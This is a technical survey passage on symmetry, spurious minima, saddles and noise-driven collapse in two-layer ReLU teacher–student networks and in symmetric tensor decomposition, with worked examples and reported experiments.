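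They suggest that type I minima may instead form along antisymmetric perturbations, which do not allow a cubic term. The type I family with isotropy ΔS_d fits this. For these perturbations, the eigenvalue has a simple formula, because they amount to rotating all the student vectors together. The angles between student vectors stay the same, so only the student–teacher terms of the loss change. In the earlier notation for this family, the eigenvalue is

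(1/2π) · [(β − γ)/(b − a) − 1/(ν sin γ)].

It is about −0.045 at d = 3, −0.006 at d = 5, 0.0015 at d = 6 and 0.017 at d = 10. The negative value at d = 3 explains why a rotation led out of the spurious minimum of the equivariant three-unit network once Xie and Smidt's constraint was removed. The value becomes positive between five and six units, so this family also loses a set of descent directions there.

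### Teachers without exact symmetry

The saddles all reach the minimum at the same moment only because the symmetry is exact. A slightly asymmetric teacher breaks this symmetry in the loss itself, which is called forced symmetry breaking. We can see its effect in the S_3 example by adding a small term 3ηx₁ (η > 0), which singles out the first coordinate.

On the line x = s(2, −1, −1), the critical points now satisfy

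s² + μs + η = 0,

which has real solutions only if μ² ≥ 4η. As μ falls to 2√η, the minimum meets one saddle and both vanish, a change known as a saddle-node bifurcation. The other two saddles, at x₁ = μ and x₂ − x₃ = ±√(9μ² + 12η), exist for every μ. Between μ = 2√η and μ = −2√η they are the only critical points. Below −2√η, a maximum and a third saddle appear as a pair.

The single collision has become two saddle-node bifurcations, and two saddles persist throughout. For every S_n, Arjevani and Field constructed a similar perturbation that produces the fewest possible saddle-node bifurcations. The minimum is 10 for S_5, with 6 curves of saddles that persist, and 52,666 for S_17, with 12,870 such curves. A typical perturbation that removes the symmetry must produce at least the minimum number of saddle-node bifurcations near the transition, and it can leave no more persistent curves than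 this construction does. They chose the perturbation for its simplicity and did not derive it from a particular asymmetric teacher.

When d is a whole number, the critical eigenvalue is not exactly zero, so a small enough change to the teacher does not change the critical point's type.

### Adding units to the student

Suppose that the teacher keeps its d units and the student has d + m. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* extends the symmetric families to these wider students by adding m rows to the weight matrix. For ΔS_d with d = 3 and m = 1, the matrix has the form

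```
a  b  b
b  a  b
b  b  a
c  c  c
```

The group permutes the first three rows together with the columns and leaves the last row in place, so the entries of the last row must all be equal. For any d, ΔS_d gives 2 + m unknowns and Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) gives 5 + 2m.

The paper studies isolated critical points of the wider network that have the same type and isotropy as those of the original network, rather than the lines of critical points that splitting produces. It covers eight families for large d: ΔS_d with zero or one extra unit, and both types of Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) with zero, one or two.

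| Isotropy and type | No extra unit | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔS_d, type I | minima | saddles | no such family |
| Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1), type I | minima | minima | saddles |
| Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1), type II | minima | minima | saddles |

Removing the less symmetric minima therefore takes more extra units. With one extra unit, the type II family still consists of spurious minima, but only for d ≥ 8 instead of d ≥ 6.

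Adding units hardly changes the loss at these points. For type II, it falls from 0.2974/d to 0.2673/d with one extra unit and 0.2672/d with two. (The paper prints these coefficients ten times too large, although its exact expression for the first, ½ − 2/π², is correct.) Extra units help mainly by creating directions in which the loss decreases from the critical point.

### Finding the descent directions

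For ΔS_d, one extra unit adds a fourth copy of the standard representation, made up of changes to the new row that sum to zero. The four copies give a 4 × 4 matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue has the leading term

¼ − (1 + √5)/(4π) ≈ −0.0075.

This eigenvalue has multiplicity d − 1, so there are d − 1 independent directions of descent among the d(d + 1) weights. All other eigenvalues are positive for large d. But the negative eigenvalue is very close to zero and the omitted terms shrink only like 1/√d, so d must be very large before the leading term alone is enough to prove that the point is a saddle.

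For type II with one extra unit, the smallest leading term in the standard representation falls from 0.091 to 0.023. The term is still positive, but the minimum is closer to the transition. A minimum near the transition is hard to reach, as in the S_3 example, and the paper uses this to explain why training finds these minima less often.

With two extra units, the full calculation becomes long, so the paper looks for descent directions that change only the last two rows of the weight matrix. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the lowest curvature in any direction, and restricting the directions cannot lower this minimum. So if the 2d × 2d block for those rows has a negative eigenvalue, the Hessian has one too. This is a special case of Cauchy's interlacing theorem, which compares the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix with those of its blocks.

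Each of the two rows contains one copy of the standard representation of S_{d−1}, so a 2 × 2 matrix is enough to find the block's eigenvalues on this representation. They are approximately 0.806 and −0.120 for large d. The negative eigenvalue has multiplicity d − 2 in the block, so by the interlacing theorem there are at least d − 2 directions of descent in the full space. Along the block's descent directions, the two units change their weights on the first d − 1 inputs, and each unit's changes add up to zero.

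### Splitting a spurious minimum

*The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) uses a different construction that needs only one extra neuron. It starts from a spurious minimum of the same model and splits one student vector w into αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1. The result is again a critical point.

To test for descent, move the two vectors apart by adding δ to one and subtracting it from the other. To second order, the loss changes by

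δᵀAδ / (2α(1 − α)).

The matrix A plays the same role as the earlier matrix for smooth activation functions. Since the curvature of a ReLU is concentrated at its kink, A depends only on the student's error at inputs where w·x = 0. Moving the two vectors apart raises the student's output near those inputs. This lowers the loss if the output there is too low on average, with each input weighted by (δ·x)². The point is therefore a saddle whenever A has a negative eigenvalue.

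Safran and colleagues proved that at least one unit has such a matrix if the student has no more units than the teacher and the student's weight vectors have a total length of at most k, the number of teacher units. Length matters because the trace of A is a positive multiple of S − T, where S is the total length of the other student vectors' components perpendicular to w, and T is the same total for the teacher vectors. If the student's vectors are short, the trace tends to be negative, and then A must have a negative eigenvalue.

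At the type I minimum with isotropy ΔS_6, for example, each of the six vectors has length 0.993, for a total of 5.96. For any one of them, S is about 4.97 and T is about 5.46. The trace is negative, so splitting any unit gives a saddle.

Safran and colleagues could not prove the length condition for every spurious minimum, so they tested it. For each network size from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from standard random weights and another 100 times from very large weights. At every minimum they found, the total length was at most k and usually just below it, and the matrix A of every unit had a negative eigenvalue. Splitting any unit at any of these minima would therefore give a saddle.

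This is consistent with type II minima surviving one extra unit. Safran and colleagues' theorem applies only to points produced by splitting, and they note that a wider student may have new minima elsewhere. The surviving type II minima are such new minima. Their loss is about 10% lower than the loss at the split points, so descent that escapes a split point could still end at another spurious minimum.

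### The landscape near the global minima

Splitting never turns a global minimum into a saddle. Safran and colleagues proved that in every global minimum of this model, each student vector is a nonnegative multiple of a teacher vector, and the multiples for each teacher vector add up to one. With extra units, student vectors can share a teacher vector in any proportion, so the global minima form continuous sets instead of isolated points.

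Extra units make the landscape around the global minima less regular. Without them, the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues near each global minimum. With any number of extra units, every neighbourhood of a global minimum where the loss is differentiable contains points with a negative Hessian eigenvalue. The function x²y² behaves similarly. Every point on the axes is a global minimum, but at (1, 0.1), close to the minimum at (1, 0), the Hessian has determinant −0.12 and therefore a negative eigenvalue.

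Safran and colleagues also ruled out two weaker conditions that researchers often use to prove convergence. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition requires the gradient to be large whenever the loss is well above its minimum. The second condition requires the gradient to point sufficiently away from a chosen global minimum, so that descent moves towards it. This second condition still holds in most directions. When each teacher vector has m equal student copies, it fails only if the copies' displacements nearly cancel for every teacher vector.

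Adding small random perturbations to gradient descent can move the weights away from these exceptional directions. Safran and colleagues proved that the perturbed method reaches a global minimum if it starts near one, but the result does not cover training from random initial weights. The proof also assumes a stronger bound on the curvature than they could prove for this network.

### How many extra units are enough

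In Safran and Shamir's original experiments, adding one unit made failures much rarer, and adding two eliminated them for students with up to 20 units. The theorems explain part of this improvement, but none of them gives a width at which every spurious minimum disappears.

More families appear as d grows, including those with two or more reversed units. According to *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, these may remain minima with two extra units. The experiments found no such minima, but they could only detect minima that training reached.

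If the units have biases, no width is guaranteed to remove all spurious minima on a finite training set, because units can be inactive on every training example, a case Fukumizu and colleagues studied. With Gaussian inputs and no biases, every unit with nonzero incoming weights is active on half of all inputs, so spurious minima can't arise this way.

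## Which symmetric minima and subspaces training reaches

Gradient descent converges to a type I or type II minimum from any starting point close enough to it, but from standard random weights it never ends at a type I minimum. The number of copies does not explain this, because the type I and type II families with isotropy Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) have equally many. The starting loss does not explain it either, because standard random weights at d = 20 have an average loss of about 6, far above the loss at either type of minimum.

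In *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani looks for a property of the loss landscape that separates the two types. The leading terms of the Hessian eigenvalues are the same for both, so Arjevani computes the next terms and uses them to study the directions in which the loss rises most slowly.

### The easiest way out of a minimum

As a sphere centered at a minimum grows, the point on it with the lowest loss traces a curve called a *tangency arc*. At each point on the arc, the gradient is parallel to the line from the minimum to that point, so the surface of equal loss is tangent to the sphere.

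For a quadratic function, the arc is a straight line. Take

L = ½(x² + 4y²),

which has curvature 1 along the x-axis and 4 along the y-axis. On the circle x = r cos θ, y = r sin θ, the loss is ½r²(1 + 3 sin²θ). It is lowest at θ = 0° and 180°, so m(r) = ½r² and the arcs run along the x-axis, the eigenvector with the smaller curvature.

Adding a cubic term bends the arcs. For

L = ½(x² + 4y²) − x²y,

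the Hessian at the origin is the same as before, but the gradient is now parallel to (x, y) along the curve x² = 3y + 2y². The arcs still leave the origin along the x-axis and then curve upwards. At r = 1.5 they reach saddles at (√2, ½) and (−√2, ½), where the loss is 0.5. Every path out of the minimum must cross the circle of radius 1.5, and the loss is at least 0.5 everywhere on that circle, so these saddles are the lowest exits.

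Arjevani proved that an arc following m(r) leaves a minimum tangentially to the eigenspace of the smallest Hessian eigenvalue. The proof must exclude functions that oscillate infinitely often near the minimum, because their lowest points may not form a curve. The ReLU loss for Gaussian inputs has no such oscillations.

### How the arcs differ between the two types

The smallest eigenvalue at every known minimum has the same leading term, ¼ − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091. The next term depends on the type of minimum and determines which kind of perturbation has the smallest eigenvalue. The table gives the first two terms and the greatest symmetry the arc can have.

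| Minimum | Smallest eigenvalue | Perturbation | Greatest symmetry of the arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, isotropy ΔS_d | 0.091 − 0.318/√d | antisymmetric | Δ(S_{d−2} × S_1 × S_1) |
| Type I, isotropy Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) | 0.091 − 0.318/√d | antisymmetric | Δ(S_{d−3} × S_1 × S_1 × S_1) |
| Type II, isotropy Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) | 0.091 − 0.101/√d | standard | Δ(S_{d−2} × S_1 × S_1) |

The arc from a type I minimum has to single out two more units, while the arc from a type II minimum can single out only one. The reason lies in the perturbations themselves. A standard perturbation can follow a list such as (3, −1, −1, −1), which treats only one unit differently. An antisymmetric perturbation whose rows sum to zero cannot do this. If all indices but one were interchangeable, swapping any two of them would force the entries between them to equal their own negatives, so those entries would be zero.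 The remaining entries would then all have the same size and could sum to zero only by vanishing. With two indices singled out, a solution exists. For d = 4, one is

```
 0   0  -1   1
 0   0  -1   1
 1   1   0  -2
-1  -1   2   0
```

Swapping the first two rows and columns leaves this matrix unchanged, but swapping the last two reverses its sign. (The theorem as printed gives the type I arcs a larger group, which includes swaps of the second kind, but this conflicts with the calculation elsewhere in the paper.)

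At the global minimum, the antisymmetric perturbations and one set of standard perturbations have exactly the same smallest eigenvalue, so the Hessian alone does not determine which of them the arc follows.

The two-term formulas are accurate only for large networks. At d = 10, the formula for the type I family with isotropy ΔS_d gives −0.010, which would wrongly imply that the minimum is a saddle.

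### Distances to other critical points

Arjevani also followed the arcs numerically, increasing r in small steps until the equations became singular, which happens when the arc reaches another critical point or branches. The table shows the distances at which this happened in the largest subspace tested, the fixed-point subspace of Δ(S_{d−3} × S_1 × S_1 × S_1).

| Minimum | d = 7 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
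| Global | none found | 1.45 |
| Type I, isotropy ΔS_d | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Type I, isotropy Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) | 0.29 | 1.01 |
| Type II, isotropy Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1) | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The distances agree with the predicted symmetries. At d = 7, the distance for the less symmetric type I minimum is 1.12 when the subspace lets two units differ from the rest, and it drops to 0.29 only when a third can differ too. For the type II minimum, letting two units differ is enough to reduce the distance from 0.90 to 0.31.

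These distances do not explain why training avoids type I minima. At d = 20 the type II minimum is closer to its nearest neighbour than the other minima are to theirs, yet training finds it regularly. The arcs also describe the landscape only near a minimum, and standard random weights at d = 20 typically start more than 4 units from even the nearest copy.

The arcs may still be connected to the avoidance of type I minima. Near a minimum, gradient flow shrinks a displacement in a direction of curvature λ as e^{−λτ}, where τ is time, so displacements in the directions of least curvature last longest and most runs arrive along those directions. A typical run into a type I minimum would therefore make its final approach along antisymmetric directions. When Arjevani and Field confined descent to a five-dimensional symmetric subspace at d = 6, it reached type I minima about as often as the others,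 which suggests that asymmetric directions help to keep ordinary runs away. But explaining the avoidance would require an estimate of how many starting points lead to each minimum, which the arcs do not provide. So far they show a difference between hidden and non-hidden minima, but not that this difference causes the avoidance.

### How noise can hold weights at a saddle

The results above concern gradient descent on the average loss. Training on small batches adds noise, and near some symmetric subspaces this noise pulls the weights toward saddles, although it might be expected to push them away from any saddle.

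Batch noise cannot separate two identical hidden units, and when two units are almost identical, the noise in the difference between them is roughly proportional to that difference. Let s be the size of the difference in one direction. A training step with learning rate η then gives

s_{t+1} = (1 − ηξ_t)s_t,

where ξ_t is the curvature of the loss on the current batch in that direction.

Suppose that ξ is −1.2 for half of the batches and 1 for the other half. The average curvature is −0.1, so the point is a saddle and descent on the average loss would leave it. With η = 0.5, a step multiplies s by 1.6 on the first kind of batch and by 0.5 on the second, so one step of each multiplies it by 0.8. After 100 steps, s has typically shrunk by a factor of about 70,000. The mean of s over many runs still grows by 5% per step, because s becomes very large in a few runs with unusually many negative-curvature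 batches.

In general, s shrinks to zero if the average of log|1 − ηξ| is negative. Ziyin expanded the logarithm to obtain an approximate condition on the learning rate,

η > −2E[ξ]/E[ξ²].

In the example, this gives 0.164, close to the exact threshold of 1/6. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the weights, adds a positive constant to every ξ. If this constant exceeds 0.1 in the example, s shrinks even without noise.

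Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, studied the same effect in continuous time. Their basic model is

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB,

where μ is the rate at which θ grows without noise, ζ is the strength of the noise, and B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. Because the noise is proportional to θ, the logarithm of θ drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2. Zero therefore attracts the process if μ < ζ²/2. A rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the starting value, and the term −ζ²/2 is the accumulated effect of such losses.

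The result can be collapse onto a local maximum. For the loss ¼(θ² − μ)² with μ > 0, zero is a maximum between two minima at ±√μ. If the noise is again ζθ, a run that starts at a positive value of θ has the long-run probability density

p(θ) ∝ θ^(2μ/ζ² − 2) e^(−θ²/ζ²).

For ζ² < μ, the density peaks at √(μ − ζ²), which is close to the minimum when the noise is weak. For ζ² between μ and 2μ, the density is highest near zero, but the weight keeps moving. Once ζ² reaches 2μ, the integral of the density formula is infinite and the process collapses to zero.

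In minibatch training, the noise strength ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so a larger learning rate can make a steeper saddle attractive.

### Limits of the one-dimensional model

Two units with d incoming weights and one outgoing weight each can differ in d + 1 directions. The weights may be attracted to the subspace along some of these directions and repelled along others, so Chen and colleagues proved only a sufficient condition for collapse in higher dimensions. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, consider noise that is equally strong in k directions perpendicular to the subspace. This noise alone traps the weights only if k = 1, because with more directions, noise at right angles to the weights' displacement from the subspace increases their distance from it. Trapping then also requires a loss that curves upwards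 or weight decay, unless the noise is concentrated in a few directions.

Attraction by noise also requires every batch to have the symmetry, which generally rules out symmetries that reorder the inputs. It therefore cannot explain the symmetry of the type II minima that training finds for the identity teacher, because that symmetry reorders the inputs as well as the units.

### Collapse in image-recognition networks

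To test for collapse in practice, Chen and colleagues trained two standard image-recognition networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative, to avoid ReLU's additional symmetries. They counted two units in a layer as identical if their weights differed by at most about 10% of the weights' size, and a unit as vanished if its incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the layer's maximum.

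After training, many layers contained large clusters of nearly identical units. Units with similar incoming weights also had similar outgoing weights, as they must in a permutation-symmetric subspace. In VGG-16, the fraction of distinct units fell sharply where the width doubles from 256 to 512 channels. Much of the extra width therefore went unused.

Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units, which fits the theory. Changing the batch size affected the number of distinct units in complicated ways, which fits less well. If only the ratio of learning rate to batch size mattered, smaller batches would have the same effect as higher learning rates.

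Ziyin ran a cleaner test on two simpler models, a linear regression with a rescaling symmetry and a matrix factorization, both trained without weight decay. At large learning rates, the regression gave sparse solutions, with many coefficients at zero, and the factorization gave low-rank solutions. These patterns disappeared when the symmetry was removed, which is direct evidence that the symmetry caused them. Ziyin also points out that the Hessians of trained networks often have many small negative eigenvalues, which is consistent with training having stopped near saddles.

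### Fractal basins

A network has many subspaces in which some units vanish or coincide, and tiny changes to the starting weights can determine which one training reaches. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Andrew Ly and Pulin Gong first show this for two tanh units with one input, trained on eight random data points. They use the whole dataset at every step, so training has no noise.

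At the very large learning rate of 2.7, gradient descent moves the weights chaotically within the subspace where the two units are identical, rather than settling at a point. This motion acts as noise. At each step, the distance from the subspace is multiplied by a varying factor. The average logarithm of this factor is negative (−0.019) even in the least stable direction, so many nearby starting points converge to the subspace.

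However, numerical evidence indicates that the chaotic motion contains repeating cycles that repel nearby weights. Weights that pass close to such a cycle can escape and end in a different subspace, where the two units have opposite weights, or they can grow without limit. Because the motion is chaotic, these escape routes come close to every starting point. The set of starting points that lead to one outcome is called its basin. The basin is then *riddled*, meaning that every neighbourhood of every point in it also contains a positive volume of points that lead elsewhere.

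The probability that a perturbation of size ε changes the outcome was approximately proportional to ε^0.08. Halving this probability would require specifying the starting weights about 6,000 times more precisely. At a learning rate of 0.1, the basins were not riddled.

Their main larger experiment used VGG-12, a 12-layer image-recognition network reduced to 12,036 weights, with tanh activation. They trained it on MNIST digits with half the labels deliberately corrupted, using a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay and a fixed order of batches. A 255 × 255 grid of starting points led to 1,772 different subspaces, each identified by which units had vanished after 30 epochs. In about 99.2% of the destinations, all the vanished units were in the same hidden layer.

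Near one reference point, the probability that two runs ended in different subspaces stayed almost constant as the perturbation shrank by ten orders of magnitude. It was 0.477 even when the perturbation only flipped the least significant bit of a weight. The effect on predictions was much smaller, with two runs disagreeing on about 2.9% of inputs. Runs that did not approach the origin had an average test accuracy of 97.6%.

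Computers cannot test arbitrarily small perturbations, so the larger experiment can show only behaviour consistent with riddling. Weight decay may also have caused some of the collapse. Results were similar without label noise and with full-batch descent, so neither corrupted labels nor batch noise is necessary for this behaviour. Learning rate matters more, because small rates made the outcomes reproducible but often worsened training.

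### Symmetries inside symmetries

Networks often have more than one level of symmetry. Swapping two hidden units can leave a network's output unchanged, and so can swapping two identical groups of units. Ramachandran and Sra studied how this nested symmetry affects collapse over time.

Their trapping theorem applies when the combined effect of drift and noise near a symmetric subspace is inward. Let Y be the squared distance from the subspace and let ε be the squared radius of a surrounding tube. For a suitable exponent α between 0 and 1, the probability that the weights ever leave the tube is at most

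E[Y₀^α]/ε^α,

where Y₀ is the starting value of Y. If α = ½ and the weights start at one tenth of the tube's radius, this bound is 10%. If they start close to the edge, the bound is close to 100% and gives almost no information.

To isolate the effect of nesting, Ramachandran and Sra arranged the same units either as one flat layer or as a binary tree, and trained both with SGD and weight decay. In the tree, each half of the units could first merge into its own cluster, and then the two clusters could merge all at once. With 32 units, 47% of the tree runs ended with a single cluster. Units in the flat layer joined clusters one at a time and ended in two clusters. Composition across layers may give deep networks a similar nesting, but the evidence is less direct because, for the larger networks, the paper tracks the effective rank of weight matrices rather than how units merge.

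Extending the theorem to Adam takes extra assumptions. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Two nearly identical units can have slightly different estimates, which pushes them apart. The extended theorem assumes that these estimates are fixed and that the inward pull is stronger than this push.

Ramachandran and Sra checked the condition on pairs of units in a Transformer as it learned modular arithmetic with AdamW, a variant of Adam with a separate weight-decay step. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the condition held at 50% to 62% of checkpoints. Sudden instabilities also interrupted the run repeatedly, and the theorem does not extend across them. The measurements support temporary trapping in this network, but they do not show that pairs of units stay merged throughout training.

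### When collapse helps and when it hurts

Collapse reduces the number of independent units, and its effect on performance depends on what those units would have learned. Chen and colleagues worked out a case where it helps. A two-layer linear student learns from noisy labels produced by a low-rank linear teacher. Under their assumptions, the strength of each singular direction evolves independently, and a direction with singular value σ stays at zero if

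σ < ηζ²/2,

where ζ is the strength of the gradient noise. The student then stays at a saddle that omits these weaker directions. Many of them come from noise in the labels, so omitting them raises the training loss but can lower the test loss. The rule depends only on strength, however, and a weak direction that belongs to the teacher disappears too.

This model also suggests why it can help to keep a high learning rate for a long time before reducing it. While the rate is high, the weak directions keep moving closer to zero. Reducing the rate by a factor of ten lowers the threshold by the same factor, so some of these directions can start to grow. The closer a direction is to zero, the longer it takes to grow, and the strongest directions recover first.

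Image-recognition networks showed a similar pattern. Their training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Keeping the rate there for longer before lowering it to 0.01 still improved the final test accuracy and left fewer distinct units. This is consistent with collapse causing the improvement, but training longer at a high learning rate may also change the network in other ways.

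The teacher–student problems above have no noise to ignore, because the labels are exact and the loss is averaged over all inputs. A student with as many units as the identity teacher needs all of them, because no two rows of a permutation matrix are equal, so the loss stays above zero if two units merge permanently. Too much collapse can also hurt networks trained on real images. In Ly and Gong's VGG-12 experiment, the runs in which all the weights approached zero did no better than chance.

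In *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2024) trained two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, starting with some of the hidden units identical. Neither SGD nor Adam could separate these units, so the weights never left the subspace in which the units are identical. Networks that started with fewer distinct units ended with higher training loss. The experiment does not show how often training reaches this subspace from ordinary random starting weights.

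Their remedy changes the weight-decay penalty from γ‖θ‖² to γ‖θ + θ₀‖², where θ is the vector of all weights and θ₀ is a small random vector that stays fixed during training. The penalty then pulls each unit towards a slightly different point. If two units have equal weights but different parts of θ₀, c₁ and c₂, the penalty's gradients differ by 2γ(c₁ − c₂), so the next step separates them. In the MNIST experiment, the final loss then no longer depended on how many units had started identical.

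The method removes the exact symmetry for almost every θ₀, but its effect is weak when γ and θ₀ are small. The strength that Ziyin and colleagues can guarantee for all symmetries at once is inversely proportional to the number of symmetries, and a layer of 512 units already has 130,816 pairs that can be swapped.

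## Whether minima have to be symmetric

The ReLU families above were found by solving equations inside a symmetric subspace, which yields only symmetric critical points, so they cannot show that minima have to be symmetric. The evidence for symmetry comes from searches that start at random points, which usually end at symmetric points in small networks and several other problems. No theorem explains this, and some invariant functions have minima with no symmetry.

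### Least symmetry breaking

Arjevani and Field proposed in 2019 that spurious minima lose as little of the global minimum's symmetry as possible. For the identity teacher, the isotropy group of a spurious minimum should then be a large subgroup of ΔS_d, and often a maximal one, meaning that no other subgroup lies between it and ΔS_d. For example, Δ(S_p × S_q) with p + q = d is maximal whenever p and q differ.

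To test this, they trained student networks with 20 inputs, running each setting 100 times from standard random weights. Every step used 1,000 new examples, and each run continued until the gradient stopped shrinking noticeably. They judged symmetry from plots of the final weights and gave no tolerance for treating two weights as equal. They also did not check whether the end points were minima.

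| Setting | Symmetry of the end points |
|---|---|
| Identity teacher, Gaussian inputs | Δ(S_p × S_q) |
| Inputs uniform between −1 and 1 | the same kind of group |
| Leaky ReLU or softplus activation | the same groups, usually with slower training |
| One or two extra student units | large subgroups of the loss's symmetry group |
| Diagonal teacher with ten 1s and ten 2s, or five each of 1, 2, 3 and 4 | large subgroups of the new teacher's isotropy group |
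| Gaussian inputs with unequal variances | similar, but not identical |
| Uniform inputs shifted towards the range 0 to 2 | disappears as the shift grows |
| Four to six layers | visible only in the layers nearest the input |

A maximal subgroup does not necessarily occur as the symmetry group of a critical point. For example, with six units, one maximal subgroup of ΔS_6 permutes three pairs of units and swaps the units within each pair. Arjevani and Field had found no critical points with this kind of symmetry.

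The shifted inputs are the clearest failure, because the loss keeps all its symmetry. Reordering the input coordinates still leaves their distribution unchanged. But when every input is positive, the teacher's ReLUs have no effect, and it computes x₁ + … + x_d. Any student whose weight matrix has nonnegative entries and columns that each sum to one computes the same function. With two inputs, a student with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8) has zero loss and no symmetry. The global minima form a continuous set, most of which is asymmetric, so they no longer have a single symmetry type that other minima could share.

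Depth also weakens the pattern. Arjevani later trained a three-layer student on the same teacher and found weights with no permutation symmetry.

Arjevani and Field said they could not prove why minima tend to be so symmetric. Tangency arcs may explain part of it, since Arjevani notes that an arc's isotropy group is a lower bound on the symmetry of the critical points it reaches.

### Tensor decomposition

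Some of these minima can be checked by hand if the activation function is a polynomial. If φ(z) = z³ and all outgoing weights are one, the student computes (w₁·x)³ + … + (w_d·x)³. Matching the identity teacher then means writing x₁³ + … + x_d³ as a sum of d cubes. This is an example of symmetric tensor decomposition, which *Symmetry Breaking in Symmetric Tensor Decomposition* (Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) studies as a test of the principle.

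A symmetric tensor of order three is an array that stores the coefficients of a cubic polynomial. The loss is the sum of squared differences between the student's array and the teacher's:

L(W) = Σ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩³ − 2Σwᵢⱼ³ + d,

where both sums run over all pairs (i, j). Permuting the rows or the columns of W only reorders the terms. Averaging the squared error over Gaussian inputs would replace ⟨w, v⟩³ by 6⟨w, v⟩³ + 9‖w‖²‖v‖²⟨w, v⟩, which has the same symmetries.

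Along the line W = tI the loss is d(t³ − 1)². It is zero at the identity and has another critical point at t = 0, where the loss is d. Setting only the last diagonal entry of the identity to zero gives a loss of 1. This matrix is also a critical point, because the derivative with respect to wᵢⱼ,

6(Σ_k⟨wᵢ, w_k⟩²w_kj − wᵢⱼ²),

is zero for every i and j. Its isotropy group is Δ(S_{d−1} × S_1), but it is a saddle. If the last entry is s, the loss is (1 − s³)², which falls as s rises above zero. Gradient flow that starts on this line with a small negative s still converges to the saddle, because the loss is higher on that side.

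Arjevani and colleagues found minima by running gradient descent from random weights, usually until the gradient norm was below 10⁻¹⁰. They reported the following symmetry groups for the identity teacher.

| Problem | Size | Reported isotropy groups |
|---|---|---|
| Order 3 | d = 12 | Δ(S_9 × S_2 × S_1), Δ(S_10 × S_2) |
| Order 5 | d = 12 | Δ(S_9 × S_1³), and Δ of S_8 with one double swap |
| Order 3, averaged over Gaussian inputs | d = 10 | Δ(S_8 × S_1²), Δ(S_6 × S_2 × S_1²) |

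Most of these groups are large but not maximal. For example, Δ(S_9 × S_2 × S_1) is a proper subgroup of Δ(S_11 × S_1). The paper therefore describes the minima as breaking the symmetry, "but not too much".

### An asymmetric spurious minimum

The group Δ(S_9 × S_2 × S_1) belongs to a minimum that already exists for three units. One example is approximately

```
 0.958  -0.164   0
-0.164   0.958   0
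 0.500   0.500   0
```

The three units together compute x₁³ + x₂³ exactly and ignore x₃, so the loss is 1. Fitting x₃³ requires weights s₁, s₂ and s₃ on the third input, which add the unwanted term 3x₃Σsᵢ(wᵢ·x)² to the output. No two of the vectors wᵢ are parallel, so the three squares are linearly independent and cannot cancel. The unwanted term raises the loss by an amount of order s², while fitting x₃³ lowers it by only 2(s₁³ + s₂³ + s₃³). For small weights the increase is larger than the decrease, so the matrix is a spurious minimum.

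Swapping the first two rows and columns leaves this matrix unchanged, but the argument never uses that symmetry. It applies equally to the matrix

```
 0.957  -0.119   0
-0.098   0.979   0
 0.500   0.400   0
```

which also computes x₁³ + x₂³, up to rounding, and has no symmetry at all. The two matrices belong to a two-parameter family of minima with the same loss. The published 12 × 12 minimum belongs to such a family too. Two of its weights that should be equal under the reported symmetry are 0.4206 and 0.4244, and with these values its units still fit eleven of the twelve cubes to within rounding error. The exact symmetry is therefore Δ(S_9 × S_1³).

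The other reported minimum for order 3 is a saddle. The only nonzero weights of its last two units are 0.984 and 0.363, both on input 11, and together the units compute x₁₁³. Giving them weights of −0.136s and s on input 12 changes the loss to about 1 − 2s³, and at s = 0.5 the loss is 0.79. Arjevani and colleagues found no negative eigenvalues in the Hessian, apart from numerical error, but a point can still be a saddle when some eigenvalues are zero.

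Polynomial equations also allow critical points to be counted exactly. If all weights are equal, the only critical points are the zero matrix and the matrix with every entry 1/d, whose loss is d − 1/d. For ΔS_d, Arjevani and colleagues eliminated one of the two unknowns to get an equation of degree 20 for the off-diagonal weight b. Apart from a factor b², the equation contains only powers of b³, so for d ≥ 3 it has at most seven different real solutions. *Symmetry & Critical Points for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition Problems* (2023) extends this work with series in fractional powers for several families of critical points.

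The results were less clear when the teacher had less symmetry. Arjevani and colleagues used a 20 × 20 matrix with −2 on the diagonal and 1 on either side of it, wrapping around at the ends, so only cyclic shifts and reversals of the order preserve the pattern. The landscape was rugged, and in the published example the gradient norm was still about 0.01 at a loss of 8.9.

### Building an asymmetric minimum

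The asymmetric minima above lie in flat families that also contain symmetric ones. A simple construction gives isolated asymmetric minima instead. Let the group swap x and y in the plane, and choose the point (2, 0). Its orbit consists of (2, 0) and (0, 2). Around each of these points, place the same dip,

−(1 − r²)³ for r < 1 and 0 otherwise,

where r is the distance from the point. Swapping x and y exchanges the two dips, so their sum is invariant. The dips do not overlap, and the curvature at the bottom of each is 6 in every direction. Both points are therefore minima, and neither is fixed by the swap.

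Because the Hessian is invertible at these minima, the implicit function theorem implies that a small smooth change to the function, invariant or not, moves them only slightly. They stay away from the line x = y, so they remain asymmetric. *Persistence of stationary motion under explicit symmetry breaking perturbation* (2017) uses the same theorem for continuous groups, where critical points form whole orbits.

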